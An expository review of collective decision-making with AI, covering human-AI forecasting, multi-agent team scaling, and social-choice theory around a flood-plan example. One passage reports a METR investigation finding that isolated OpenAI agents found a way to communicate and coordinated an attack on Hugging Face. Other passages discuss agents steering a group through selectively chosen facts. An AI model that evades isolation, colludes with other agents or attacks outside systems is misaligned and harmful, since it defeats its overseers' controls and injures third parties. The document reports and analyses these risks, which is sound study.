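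The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or image, the estimate was positive (0.19) but too uncertain to rule out zero. On this evidence, an AI agent might help residents more in drafting a fourth flood plan than in choosing among the three they have.

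Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The pattern was the same, with people using AI beating people alone by 0.53 but trailing whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The shortfall looks larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so it may not have grown.

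AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included a measurement of how the AI performed alone. The exact figures therefore deserve some caution. The conclusion is still convincing because two almost entirely separate sets of experiments, one of them analysed by conventional methods, support it.

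The new analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had planned such a division. The finding makes sense because people with their own part to do don't need to judge, case by case, whether to overrule the AI. But it is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

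A farmer could still improve the forecast of nine AI models, as in the earlier calculation, but only if her errors differ from theirs and the group gives her judgement the right weight. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) identifies the same two conditions in its review of mixed groups. It cites teams of people and AI that diagnosed patients better than either could alone when their errors were diverse. People who decide for themselves how far to trust an AI often get the weight wrong, and a formula fitted to past results might do better.

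### Forecasting against machines

From mid-2024 to mid-2025, the forecasting website Metaculus tested AI systems against professional forecasters every quarter. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the professionals won all four times, and by a larger margin at the end than at the beginning. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put the professionals ahead but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

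In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's running comparison between AI systems and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several systems' scores had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

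The July result calls for caution. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute lists the same caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Also, no difference was found in July, but one may still exist.

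*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares ForecastBench forecasters with the prediction markets that supply some of the benchmark's questions. Forecasters receive the current market price with each of these questions. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 had done worse on the market questions than they would have by repeating the price. None had reliably done better, including the superforecasters and the top AI system. If the market counts as a member of the group, everyone else has so far failed the best-member test on these questions.

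Even so, the best AI systems probably now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls the tournament wins "exhibition results" but accepts that AI is close to human performance. It adds that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. So some "human" entries in these contests may be combinations of people and AI.

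It is much less clear whether such combinations beat the AI alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors to predict which of 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were all still raising money, so nobody could look up the answers. The researchers scored each predicted ranking by its correlation with the final one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model scored 0.74. Neither pooled forecasts nor combinations of people and AI beat that model.

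This comparison is demanding because nobody knew which model would come first until the projects had closed. With only 30 projects, several other models that scored above 0.60 might have come first in a different month. An investor who had to choose a model in advance might have done well to pool several. But the people scored so far below the leading models that giving the people much weight would probably have made the forecast worse.

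Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI rather than choosing between them. In theory, the combination can outperform either alone if the superforecasters' errors differ from the AI's. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. But the study compared people who had help with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the assisted people forecast better than the AI alone. Superforecasters who research questions with the same AI system also lose some of the independence that would make their forecasts worth adding.

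People may have more to offer on the forecasts that decisions depend on. The districts need to know how much damage a flood would do with the wall and without it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts its author spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually. If they are right, people are still better than AI at these forecasts, though their lead may not last long. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two.

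### Does taking part keep people in control?

Rosenberg argues that if large groups of people deliberate with AI agents, the people keep control of the decision and their values stay in it. This argument for mixed groups does not depend on people being good forecasters. He expects that managers will increasingly leave important decisions to AI agents once the agents seem to know more and reason better than employees. He thinks this would be dangerous, because many decisions need human values and interests as well as knowledge.

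The first half of this is sound. A resident who tells her group that losing the cemetery would be worse than losing the sports hall adds information that river gauges don't record. An AI system might have guessed it, but it is better to ask her. However, she could tell the group what matters to her and still have no power over the result, and the studies give some idea of how that could happen.

In the baseball trial, the agents sent only 18% of the messages in their rooms, but if even half of the improvement in picking winners was real, they changed a good many decisions. The designers told the agents to supply facts and reasoning, not opinions, but choosing which facts to supply also gave them influence. In one conversation that Schumann and colleagues reproduce, a group's preference for Boston over San Francisco weakened after the agent pointed out that San Francisco's pitcher had been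 doing well. This influence is harmless in baseball, and Boston won anyway, but an agent that often mentioned the cost of moving graves and never the cost of rebuilding a sports hall could sway the flood decision without making a false statement or being especially skilled at persuasion.

Speed makes this harder to notice. The agents in that trial were designed to speak about as often as people did. At that rate, each agent made about three remarks in the four and a half minutes allowed per question, so the people in a room could follow everything their agent said. But an agent that keeps to this pace gives up most of its advantage. If personal agents exchanged thousands of arguments in the same time, the residents could read only a summary written by a program. Hemmatian and colleagues expect that a person who directs many AI agents will have more to check and will catch fewer errors. They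 offer this as a conjecture to test, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong unless checking also gets much faster.

If a group insists that people make the final decision, Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that its answers to questions of fact will be less accurate whenever the AI is the better judge. A council that overrules an AI's better flood forecast will sometimes leave people in the path of the water, and after the first such mistake it would face strong pressure to let the AI decide. Rosenberg hopes that a mixed group would avoid this choice between accuracy and human control by outperforming all its members, human and AI. Nobody would then have a reason to remove the people. So far, the evidence for such groups is weakest when the AI is already better than the people, which is the case he worries about.

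People lose no accuracy by deciding questions of value themselves, so it is sensible to let the AI do more of the forecasting and leave the choice of objective to people. A similar division of labour did well in *AutoAnalysis*. But this arrangement needs some safeguards. Suppose an AI agent cuts a thousand possible plans down to three, all of which flood the same district. The residents can then debate freely and vote, but that district will flood whichever plan they choose. To control the outcome, they would need to see what the agent had left out and be able to have the agent revise the list.

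The swarm experiments don't test whether members' values shape the result, because gumballs, puzzles and ball games all have answers or scores that don't depend on what anyone wants. The closest is an early session in which 80 people discussed candidates for the Republican presidential nomination and settled on a favourite within six minutes, giving over 200 reasons. They may have agreed from the start or gone along with what the agents relayed, and a secret ballot before and after the discussion would help show which. A stronger test would be to give the agents a hidden slant towards one option and measure how often people noticed. If more capable agents got their option chosen more often, people would be taking part in the decision without controlling it.

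It also matters who is in the group. Rosenberg writes mainly about large organisations, whose staff would deliberate but may not share the values of everyone the decision affects. A construction company's staff could deliberate with excellent AI agents, keep complete control of the result, and still agree to build a wall that floods a neighbouring village.

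## Groups made of AI agents

If personal agents exchange thousands of arguments while the people they represent read a summary, the agents do most of the reasoning in a collective decision system. The quality of the system's decisions then depends heavily on whether a group of AI agents reasons better than a single agent would. For that to happen, the group has to gain more from having many members than it loses by coordinating them.

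### What numbers add and what they cost

The simplest gain is speed. Suppose one agent would need 100 hours to compare the three flood plans. Several agents could split 90 of those hours by each taking a stretch of river, but one agent would have to spend the other ten combining the results. Ten agents would finish in 10 + 90/10 = 19 hours, and a hundred in 10.9. Adding more agents could never bring the time below ten hours, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

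Coordination makes the limit stricter. If every agent in the group adds six minutes of reading reports and settling clashes, the time in hours for n agents is

T(n) = 10 + 90/n + 0.1n

This is shortest with 30 agents, who take 16 hours. A group of 300 would take about 40.

Agents can also specialise. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. One agent could fill its context with soil surveys and another with compensation law, whereas a single agent might have to keep switching between the two.

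On long tasks, agents may gain most from checking one another's work. If a plan takes 20 steps and an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, the whole plan is right only about 67% of the time. A second agent that catches and corrects half of the wrong steps raises this to about 82%. It will catch fewer if it accepts the first agent's figures without checking them, or if it is a copy of the first, since language models often make the same mistakes. If one agent misreads the height of an embankment, the others can repeat the error in every later calculation and appear to confirm it.

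Information is also lost when agents hand work to each other. An agent that has read 200 pages of surveys sends the others a paragraph, and has to guess which details they will need. For example, the soil specialist may leave out a ditch behind the school because it seems unimportant, when the evacuation planner needs to know about it.

### DeepMind's collective route

In a Google DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues count groups of AI agents among four routes to superintelligence. They think such a group could form by design or without anyone planning it. A company might build an organisation of agents, such as a fully automated corporation, to carry out plans too large for any one of them. Or agents might trade services with one another until prices directed each task to the agent that did it best. The researchers suggest that the group's ability might grow in proportion to its size,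 or faster.

Part of their case is that AI agents can be copied. A human hydrologist takes decades to train, and her experience is lost when she dies. Developers could train one AI agent on every available river record, run ten thousand copies of it during a wet winter, and stop most of them in spring without losing what they had learned. Copies of the same model can also share what they learn directly, by averaging the changes that training makes to each copy.

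Copies of an agent may also become very cheap to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. After ten years at that rate, running a million agents would cost about as much as running one does now. They warn that recent trends may not last and that useful work may come to need larger, more expensive models.

What a million copies could do together is much less certain. The report attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialisation. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether they can also gain from diversity, perhaps by starting with different instructions or documents.

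How much extra copies of an agent help depends on how its chance of success varies between questions. Suppose an agent solves 30% of a set of hard questions on average, and a reliable checker can recognise a right answer. If every attempt at every question had an independent 30% chance of success, ten copies would solve about 97% of the questions. If the agent instead had a 75% chance on two fifths of the questions and no chance on the rest, its average would still be 30%, but ten copies would solve only about 40%, and even a million copies could not exceed 40%.

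Giving the copies different documents would help with some of the questions they all get wrong. If none has seen the farmer's drainage records, one copy can read them and tell the others. But different documents won't help if training left the model unable to reason about groundwater. So near-identical models could probably gain a good deal from working together when information is scattered, and much less when they all lack the same skill.

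Specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, because the specialists are usually one general model with different prompts. Telling a model to act as a hydrologist doesn't add to its knowledge of hydrology, though it may help the model use the knowledge it has. The gains from using a group therefore often come from agents working in parallel.

If specialisation did begin to save resources, Genewein and colleagues think a group could reinvest the savings in more agents, which would allow narrower specialists and further savings. Human societies grew more capable partly in this way. The researchers point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. They say there are arguments both for and against this loop becoming important for AI.

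They also consider a possible limit on individual models, which their co-author Alexander Lerchner calls the "abstraction barrier". Models trained on human writing may be able to recombine our concepts but not form new ones. For example, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to reach general relativity. The report suggests that a large group might become superintelligent even if this barrier held each member near human level. That seems right for tasks that mainly need speed and breadth. But a million copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all lack the same concepts. To form them, the copies would probably have to run experiments and learn from the results, as human scientists did, and experiments take time no matter how many agents there are.

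### Two million agents on MoltBook

MoltBook is a platform where more than two million agents post and comment as they choose. It let researchers see what a very large group of agents does when nobody organises it. In the Superminds Test of April 2026, Li and colleagues added their own agents, which looked like ordinary members and posted problems with known answers. These agents did not steer the discussion afterwards.

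The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many fields. Of the posts asking these questions, 98.4% drew no comments. An AI judge read each full thread and found that the discussion had reached the right answer on only three questions (0.14%). Two of the models that commonly power MoltBook's agents did far better alone, with GPT-5.2 getting 7.0% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 getting 15.7%.

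The gap mostly reflects questions that drew no comments. On the 35 questions that did, the threads got three right (8.6%), compared with five (14.3%) for GPT-5.2 and seven (20.0%) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so chance could account for the difference. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same 35 questions for another part of the study, it also got only three right. The threads clearly didn't beat the best single model, but these results can't show whether discussion did any harm.

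Of the 111 comments, about three to a thread, 76.5% were superficial or irrelevant, offering praise or interest instead of work on the problem. Li and colleagues removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the rest to nine models as extra context. Three of the models then answered more questions correctly, five answered fewer and one answered the same number. GPT-5.1 corrected its answer to a geometry question after reading a comment about how squaring each coordinate distorts a shape, an example of how a good discussion might have helped.

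An easier task tested whether the agents would combine scattered information. Li and colleagues posted 103 school-level arithmetic problems and had other agents supply the facts needed in separate comments, such as how many basketball games a player had each year and how many points she scored in each. Ninety-three posts drew no outside comments. The other ten drew 17 comments, of which 12 attempted an answer, and 11 of those were correct. The agents that replied could evidently combine the facts, although the agents most likely to succeed may have been the ones that chose to reply.

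In the simplest task, counting, a post gave a number and a rule, and the next agent only had to continue the sequence. Of 50 such posts, 35 drew no response. The other 15 drew 17 comments, of which six continued the count correctly and ten were off-topic or spam. Interaction was similarly limited in a wider sample of MoltBook's posts, where popular posts attracted more agents but very few exchanges went beyond a single round of replies.

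The Superminds Test is good evidence that putting capable agents on a shared platform does not make them a capable group. It is much weaker evidence of how well two million agents could reason together, because only a handful took part in any discussion. The agents were not told to solve the problems and apparently had no reward for trying, so the test is also weak evidence of what they could do if organized for the task. Li and colleagues conclude that future groups will probably need some way to sustain interaction and share context.

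Agents can also communicate heavily without anyone arranging it. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, then sent investigators into OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to join the attack.

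These figures don't show that the group was more capable than its best member. Seven hundred agents might have achieved no more than ten would have, and many of the messages may have been repetition. But silence like that on MoltBook is evidently not a fixed trait of AI agents, and developers can't assume that agents set up separately will act separately.

### Designed teams on an equal budget

When a designer assigns the work, agents do respond to one another, and the difficulty is to tell whether cooperation helped or the team simply did more computing. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure called the collaboration gain:

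Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Here Φ_M is the team's performance and Φ_S is the best performance one agent can achieve with the whole team's budget. If Γ is above 1, cooperation itself has improved performance.

A team can pass the best-member test and still fall short of this standard. Suppose an agent with one hour of computing solves 40% of a set of problems, and a team of five such agents, with an hour each, solves 60%. The team easily beats its best member. But if one agent with five hours to redraft and check its own work would solve 62%, Γ is about 0.97, and the council would have done slightly better with that agent than with the team.

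Whether that matters depends on the council's problem. If the river will peak tonight, five agents that finish in one hour are more useful than one agent that takes five hours, even if their answer is slightly worse. It also isn't always clear what counts as one agent. A program that has a model write five drafts and choose the best does about the same computing as five separate copies and a judge.

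Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to compare single agents with teams fairly. They tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their outputs. A centralised team has a lead agent that assigns work and checks results. The members of a decentralised team debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines a lead agent with some direct contact between the others. The table gives the average success rate of single agents and the range of changes across the four kinds of team. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as about 81%.

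| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in a video game | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%. The software and command-line sets had only 20 tasks each, so the small differences there mean little. The difference between financial analysis and crafting is far too large to dismiss this way, and the records of the runs help explain it.

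Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. In one centralised team, the first agent took regulation and news, the second read company filings, the third studied the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. A single agent worked through the sources one after another and examined none of them in depth. Crafting in the game Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the stones into place. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

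Choosing a flood plan involves both kinds of work. Agents could study the soil, the costs and the legal position separately, as the financial team did, but a single agent might do better at designing the walls, because the design of each wall depends on the others.

Lead agents caught some mistakes. Single agents overlooked facts they had already established at a rate of between about 16% and 25%, compared with 8% for centralised teams. More elaborate organisation also introduced new errors, such as misunderstood messages and clashing assignments, which occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

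Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, but that figure is an estimate, based on records of the runs, of the extra work caused by failures. When errors are counted as failed tasks, teams made roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many as single agents. The independent teams also had an unusually poor aggregation rule, because the program that joined their outputs did not compare the answers or take a vote. Their bad results are therefore weak evidence about groups that do either.

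The paper's claim that budgets were equal is not entirely convincing either. It states that single agents and teams had the same total budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. But it also reports that centralised teams had almost the same success rate as single agents and less than a third as many successes per token. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, their losses are even worse than they look, and some of their gain in financial analysis may have come from extra computing.

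Kim and colleagues also say that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Declining returns make sense, since a very good agent leaves less to fix. But the table fits the 45% figure only loosely. Some teams gained on office work, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and others lost as much as 19% on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34% of the time. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakens once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. The main finding that still holds is that performance is better on tasks that single agents do well, which is less surprising.

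Their formula for choosing a team may be more useful than the ceiling. Using features of the task and the model, it picked the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the cases they had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. Williams wants his platform to choose a suitable method for each problem, and the formula is a small working example of that idea. But the held-back cases came from the same six sets of tasks, and the formula predicted success rates poorly for a set that wasn't used to build it, so it is still far from a general way to choose a method.

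### Different models and scattered text

Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams of mixed models on the web research tasks. Those with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated gained 2.0 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Mixing models ought to help if copies share blind spots, but these teams combined strong models with weaker ones, so the loss in ability could offset any gain from variety. A better test would mix models that are equally good but fail on different questions.

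Giving the stronger model the right job may matter more. For all three companies whose models were tested, centralised teams did better with strong workers under a weak lead agent than with weak workers under a strong one. This is a reason not to spend most of the budget on the lead agent, at least when the task is finding information on the web.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a newer study that limited the amount of reasoning directly, compares one agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. To find out who was mayor when a town's oldest bridge opened, for example, an agent has to identify the bridge, find its opening date and then look up the mayor. The study reports that single agents matched or beat the teams across three families of models when both had the same number of tokens for thinking. It concludes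 that many of the gains other researchers have reported for teams came from extra computing or from the way models handle their context.

Teams could do better than a single agent when that agent used the text it was given poorly enough. This exception fits DeepMind's suggestion that dividing the work could get round the limits of one model's context. In the districts, an agent that can read and use all the flood reports should probably work alone, but if it starts to miss things because there are so many, splitting them between agents may help despite the handovers. The advantage could shrink as models learn to handle longer texts.

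### From nine agents to millions

Kim and colleagues tested larger teams with two of Google's models, but stopped at nine agents. The weaker model did best with seven. The stronger one reached its peak earlier when the agents debated as equals, and gained little from a lead agent's team beyond five. Using results from the smaller teams, they estimate that the number of turns of reasoning grows with the number of agents n as

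turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling the size of a team therefore roughly triples the number of turns. Ten agents would need about 157 turns, compared with an average of 7.2 for one agent alone. On a fixed budget, each turn would have to be much shorter.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites four other studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or reversed. Its title refers to the book *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

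Results from nine agents can't rule out DeepMind's route, because nobody would run a million agents as a single debate. A debate among a thousand agents would involve 499,500 pairs, but if each supervisor oversees ten agents, a thousand workers need only 111 supervisors and 1,110 links. A fact from the riverbank would pass through three reports to reach the top agent, and if each report keeps a detail 90% of the time, the detail arrives 73% of the time. The workers could also store everything they find where the top agent can search it, but that agent would still need to know about the ditch to search for it.

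## Defining what is best for the group

A system that forecasts every flood correctly still can't choose a plan until somebody defines a good result. Williams says a good hive mind optimises for all its members, but the plans help some members more than others. Suppose the three districts score each plan by how well off it would leave their residents, and that, for now, a point represents the same amount of well-being in every district.

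| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Total | Worst-off district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| Plan B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Plan C | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 4 |

A majority vote doesn't produce a winner. Districts 1 and 2 prefer A to B, districts 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and districts 1 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever plan they adopt, two districts would prefer another. If they vote on two plans at a time, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. More evidence about the river wouldn't help, because no district is mistaken.

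A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group by how its members fare or what they prefer. Ranking by total welfare puts plan A first, while ranking only by the welfare of the worst-off district puts plan B first.

Both results depend on the assumption about units. If a unit in district 3 is worth two units elsewhere, its scores become 2, 12 and 8. The totals become 20, 24 and 22, so B has the highest total, although every district still ranks the plans as it did before. If a unit there is worth ten, the scores become 10, 60 and 40. B still has the highest total, but the worst-off district now has 9 under plan A, 6 under B and 4 under C, so A replaces B as the best plan for the worst-off district.

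Surveys of health, income and sleep can help compare districts, but somebody has to decide how to convert the answers into a common unit. That decision can be built into software without anyone noticing. For example, a program might add up residents' ratings of each plan from 0 to 10, which assumes that everyone's scale is the same.

### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

A group could try to avoid these comparisons by using only its members' rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow investigated this around 1950. He looked for a rule that turns members' rankings into a complete group ranking without cycles, and he asked it to meet four conditions:

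- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings that the members might have.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when a finite group of two or more people has three or more options. Majority voting meets the last three, but it gives a cycle instead of a ranking for some combinations of rankings, including the districts'.

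Each way around the theorem gives something up. One is to drop the unrestricted domain and hope that preferences follow a simple pattern. If the plans differed only in wall height, and every resident had a favourite height and liked a plan less the further it was from that height, majority votes would not cycle. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite would win. The three flood plans can't be lined up like this, because the middle plan in such a line is never anybody's last choice, and each of these plans is the last choice of one district.

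Dropping independence allows scoring rules such as the Borda count, which gives a plan more points the higher a member ranks it. If each district gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its third, the three plans tie on three points each. Suppose somebody then proposes plan D, a slightly worse copy of B that every district ranks just below B. With 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, B gets 6, A gets 5, C gets 4 and D gets 3, so adding D makes B the winner even though no district prefers D to B. This weakness matters more when AI agents can write many plans quickly.

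A group could also give up a consistent ranking and declare two plans equal unless everyone agrees on which is better. That gives each member a veto, and all three flood plans tie. Dropping the Pareto condition would allow a fixed ranking that ignores what everyone wants, and dropping non-dictatorship would let district 1 decide everything.

The remaining way out is to use more information than rankings contain. A ranking doesn't show that if the group moves from B to A, district 3 loses five units and the others gain three each. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds with numbers in place of rankings if each member's numbers measure only that member's own strength of preference and nobody can compare them with another member's. Most theories of group welfare therefore allow some comparison between people, but they differ in how they use it.

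### Should the group add up welfare?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a group should add. His argument starts from how people choose under risk. District 1 scores C, A and B at 10, 9 and 6. This could mean that it is indifferent between getting A for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of C and a 25% chance of B, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. Anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few conditions of consistency behaves as if they had such scores and wanted the highest average. Harsanyi assumed that every member chooses in this way, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's score must then be a weighted sum of its members' scores, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking:

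W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is member i's score and wᵢ is the weight that the group gives it.

The assumptions rule out a group that cares only about whoever ends up worst off. Suppose one plan gives two towns 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. If a coin decides between the plans, each town expects 5, so both prefer the coin to a safe plan that gives each of them 4. The group would reject the coin because one town is certain to end up with 0, even though both towns prefer it.

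The theorem does not determine the weights. Plan A is best if the districts have equal weights, and plan B is best if district 3 has twice the weight of the others, so choosing weights raises the same problem as choosing units. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who must choose a plan while having an equal chance of being any member of the group. That person would expect about 6.3 from plan A and 6 from each of the others. But to calculate these figures, they would still have to compare life in district 3 with life in district 1.

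Sen objected that the scores in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between lotteries and needn't measure welfare. A cautious farmer and a bold one might be equally well off in every outcome and still have different scores. The theorem shows that a consistent group adds up its members' scores. Sen's objection seems right, so this supports adding up welfare only if there are other grounds for thinking that the scores measure it.

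Sen also objected that a sum ignores how welfare is distributed, and he used the example of a disabled person to show the problem. Suppose two households share £100,000 of flood relief. The first household's welfare is the square root of its share in thousands of pounds. The second gets half as much welfare from the same amount because of a disability. Total welfare is highest when the first household gets £80,000 and the second gets £20,000, which gives them about 8.9 and 2.2 units of welfare. The disabled household gets less money because the same amount does less for it. Someone who favours adding can reply that a sum usually helps the poor, since a pound normally does more for them than for the rich. This is true of most relief funds, but not of the cases where people need help most.

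The philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst off, though he applied the idea to a society's basic institutions and to goods such as income, not to the welfare produced by a single flood plan. He thought people who did not know their future position in society would refuse to gamble on it. Harsanyi answered that somebody who always planned for the worst outcome could never cross a street. Taken literally, giving priority to the worst off would also mean choosing 6, 6 and 6 over 100, 100 and 5.

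A milder version counts every gain, but counts it for more when the person who gets it is badly off. One way is to add the square roots of the districts' scores, which gives 7.00 for plan A, 7.35 for B and 7.16 for C. Other powers give the badly off more or less priority, and no measurement can show which power is correct. Raising each score to a power above about 0.8 before adding still favours A, and a power below that favours B.

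Some priority for the worst off seems hard to reject, and a computer could help a group decide how much. If the units are comparable, any such priority rules out plan C, because plan B has the same total and spreads it evenly. The program could show the districts that the choice between A and B depends on whether three units each for districts 1 and 2 justify a loss of five for district 3, but the districts would have to decide that themselves.

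### Present wishes, informed wishes and well-being

The scores also depend on how the districts define being well off. A resident might oppose a wall because she thinks it would flood her cellar. Her present preference is against the wall, but if she would support it after learning from a survey that her cellar would stay dry, her informed preference is for it. She might also want to stay in her damp house even after a doctor has explained how it is harming her lungs. Her present and informed preferences would then both be to stay, although moving might be better for her well-being.

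Present preferences are the easiest to check, since the group can ask. But people want things because of false beliefs, and Sen pointed out that people deprived for a long time may learn to want very little. If district 3 has flooded for generations, its residents might give plan A a 4 where other people would give it a 1. Measures of well-being, such as health or happiness, avoid this problem and also cover babies, who can't state preferences. Their drawback is that someone else decides what is good for the residents, who may reasonably object.

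In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) took informed preference much further. In his example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up longer together. The AI would act where these predicted wishes agree.

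Agreement here depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and a wish should count for less the harder it would be to explain to the person who is supposed to have it. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the young AI would call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

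Yudkowsky argued that programmers deserve no more say than anybody else, and that any list of moral principles they wrote would preserve their mistakes. People once accepted slavery, and later generations may be equally horrified by something that seems normal now. Nick Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents the idea as an alternative to programming in a particular moral theory. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting procedure that could replace itself if people's predicted wishes were against it. He was revising it as he wrote, and worried that his rules about agreement would make it too hard to change.

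LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says the two main problems are that such a system would be extremely difficult to build and that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky's answer to the second problem was to leave options open where people's wishes diverge. That works for some choices but not for a flood, because the water has to go somewhere. If the AI does nothing, the district that already floods will flood again, so a rule that makes plans easier to block than to adopt favours the districts that are dry now.

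The predictions might also depend on the order in which people learn things. A resident who hears from families that lost their farms before studying the budget may end up with different values from one who studies the budget first. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting definitions might lead to different results. He was content as long as each result was a good place to live, but the districts would care a great deal which one they got.

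The proposal also has the problem of units, because the AI has to compare how strongly different people want things before it can say that the wishes of 10% outweigh those of 60%. With more knowledge, the resident would correct her mistake about her cellar, but nobody would learn from it how much her cellar matters compared with a farmer's field.

Yudkowsky warned that people trying to help a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's wishes while that person protests. He thought an AI needed different precautions, but people would own and run a collective decision system, at least at first, so his warning applies to it. It is safer to learn the resident's informed preference by showing her the survey and asking her again.

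### Who counts as a member

The members of a collective decision system who contribute knowledge don't have to be the same as those whose welfare counts. An AI agent may contribute a forecast without having any welfare to consider, while a baby's welfare counts even though it contributes nothing to the forecast. If a resident runs a thousand copies of her personal agent, the system may learn a little more about her, but her welfare still counts only once.

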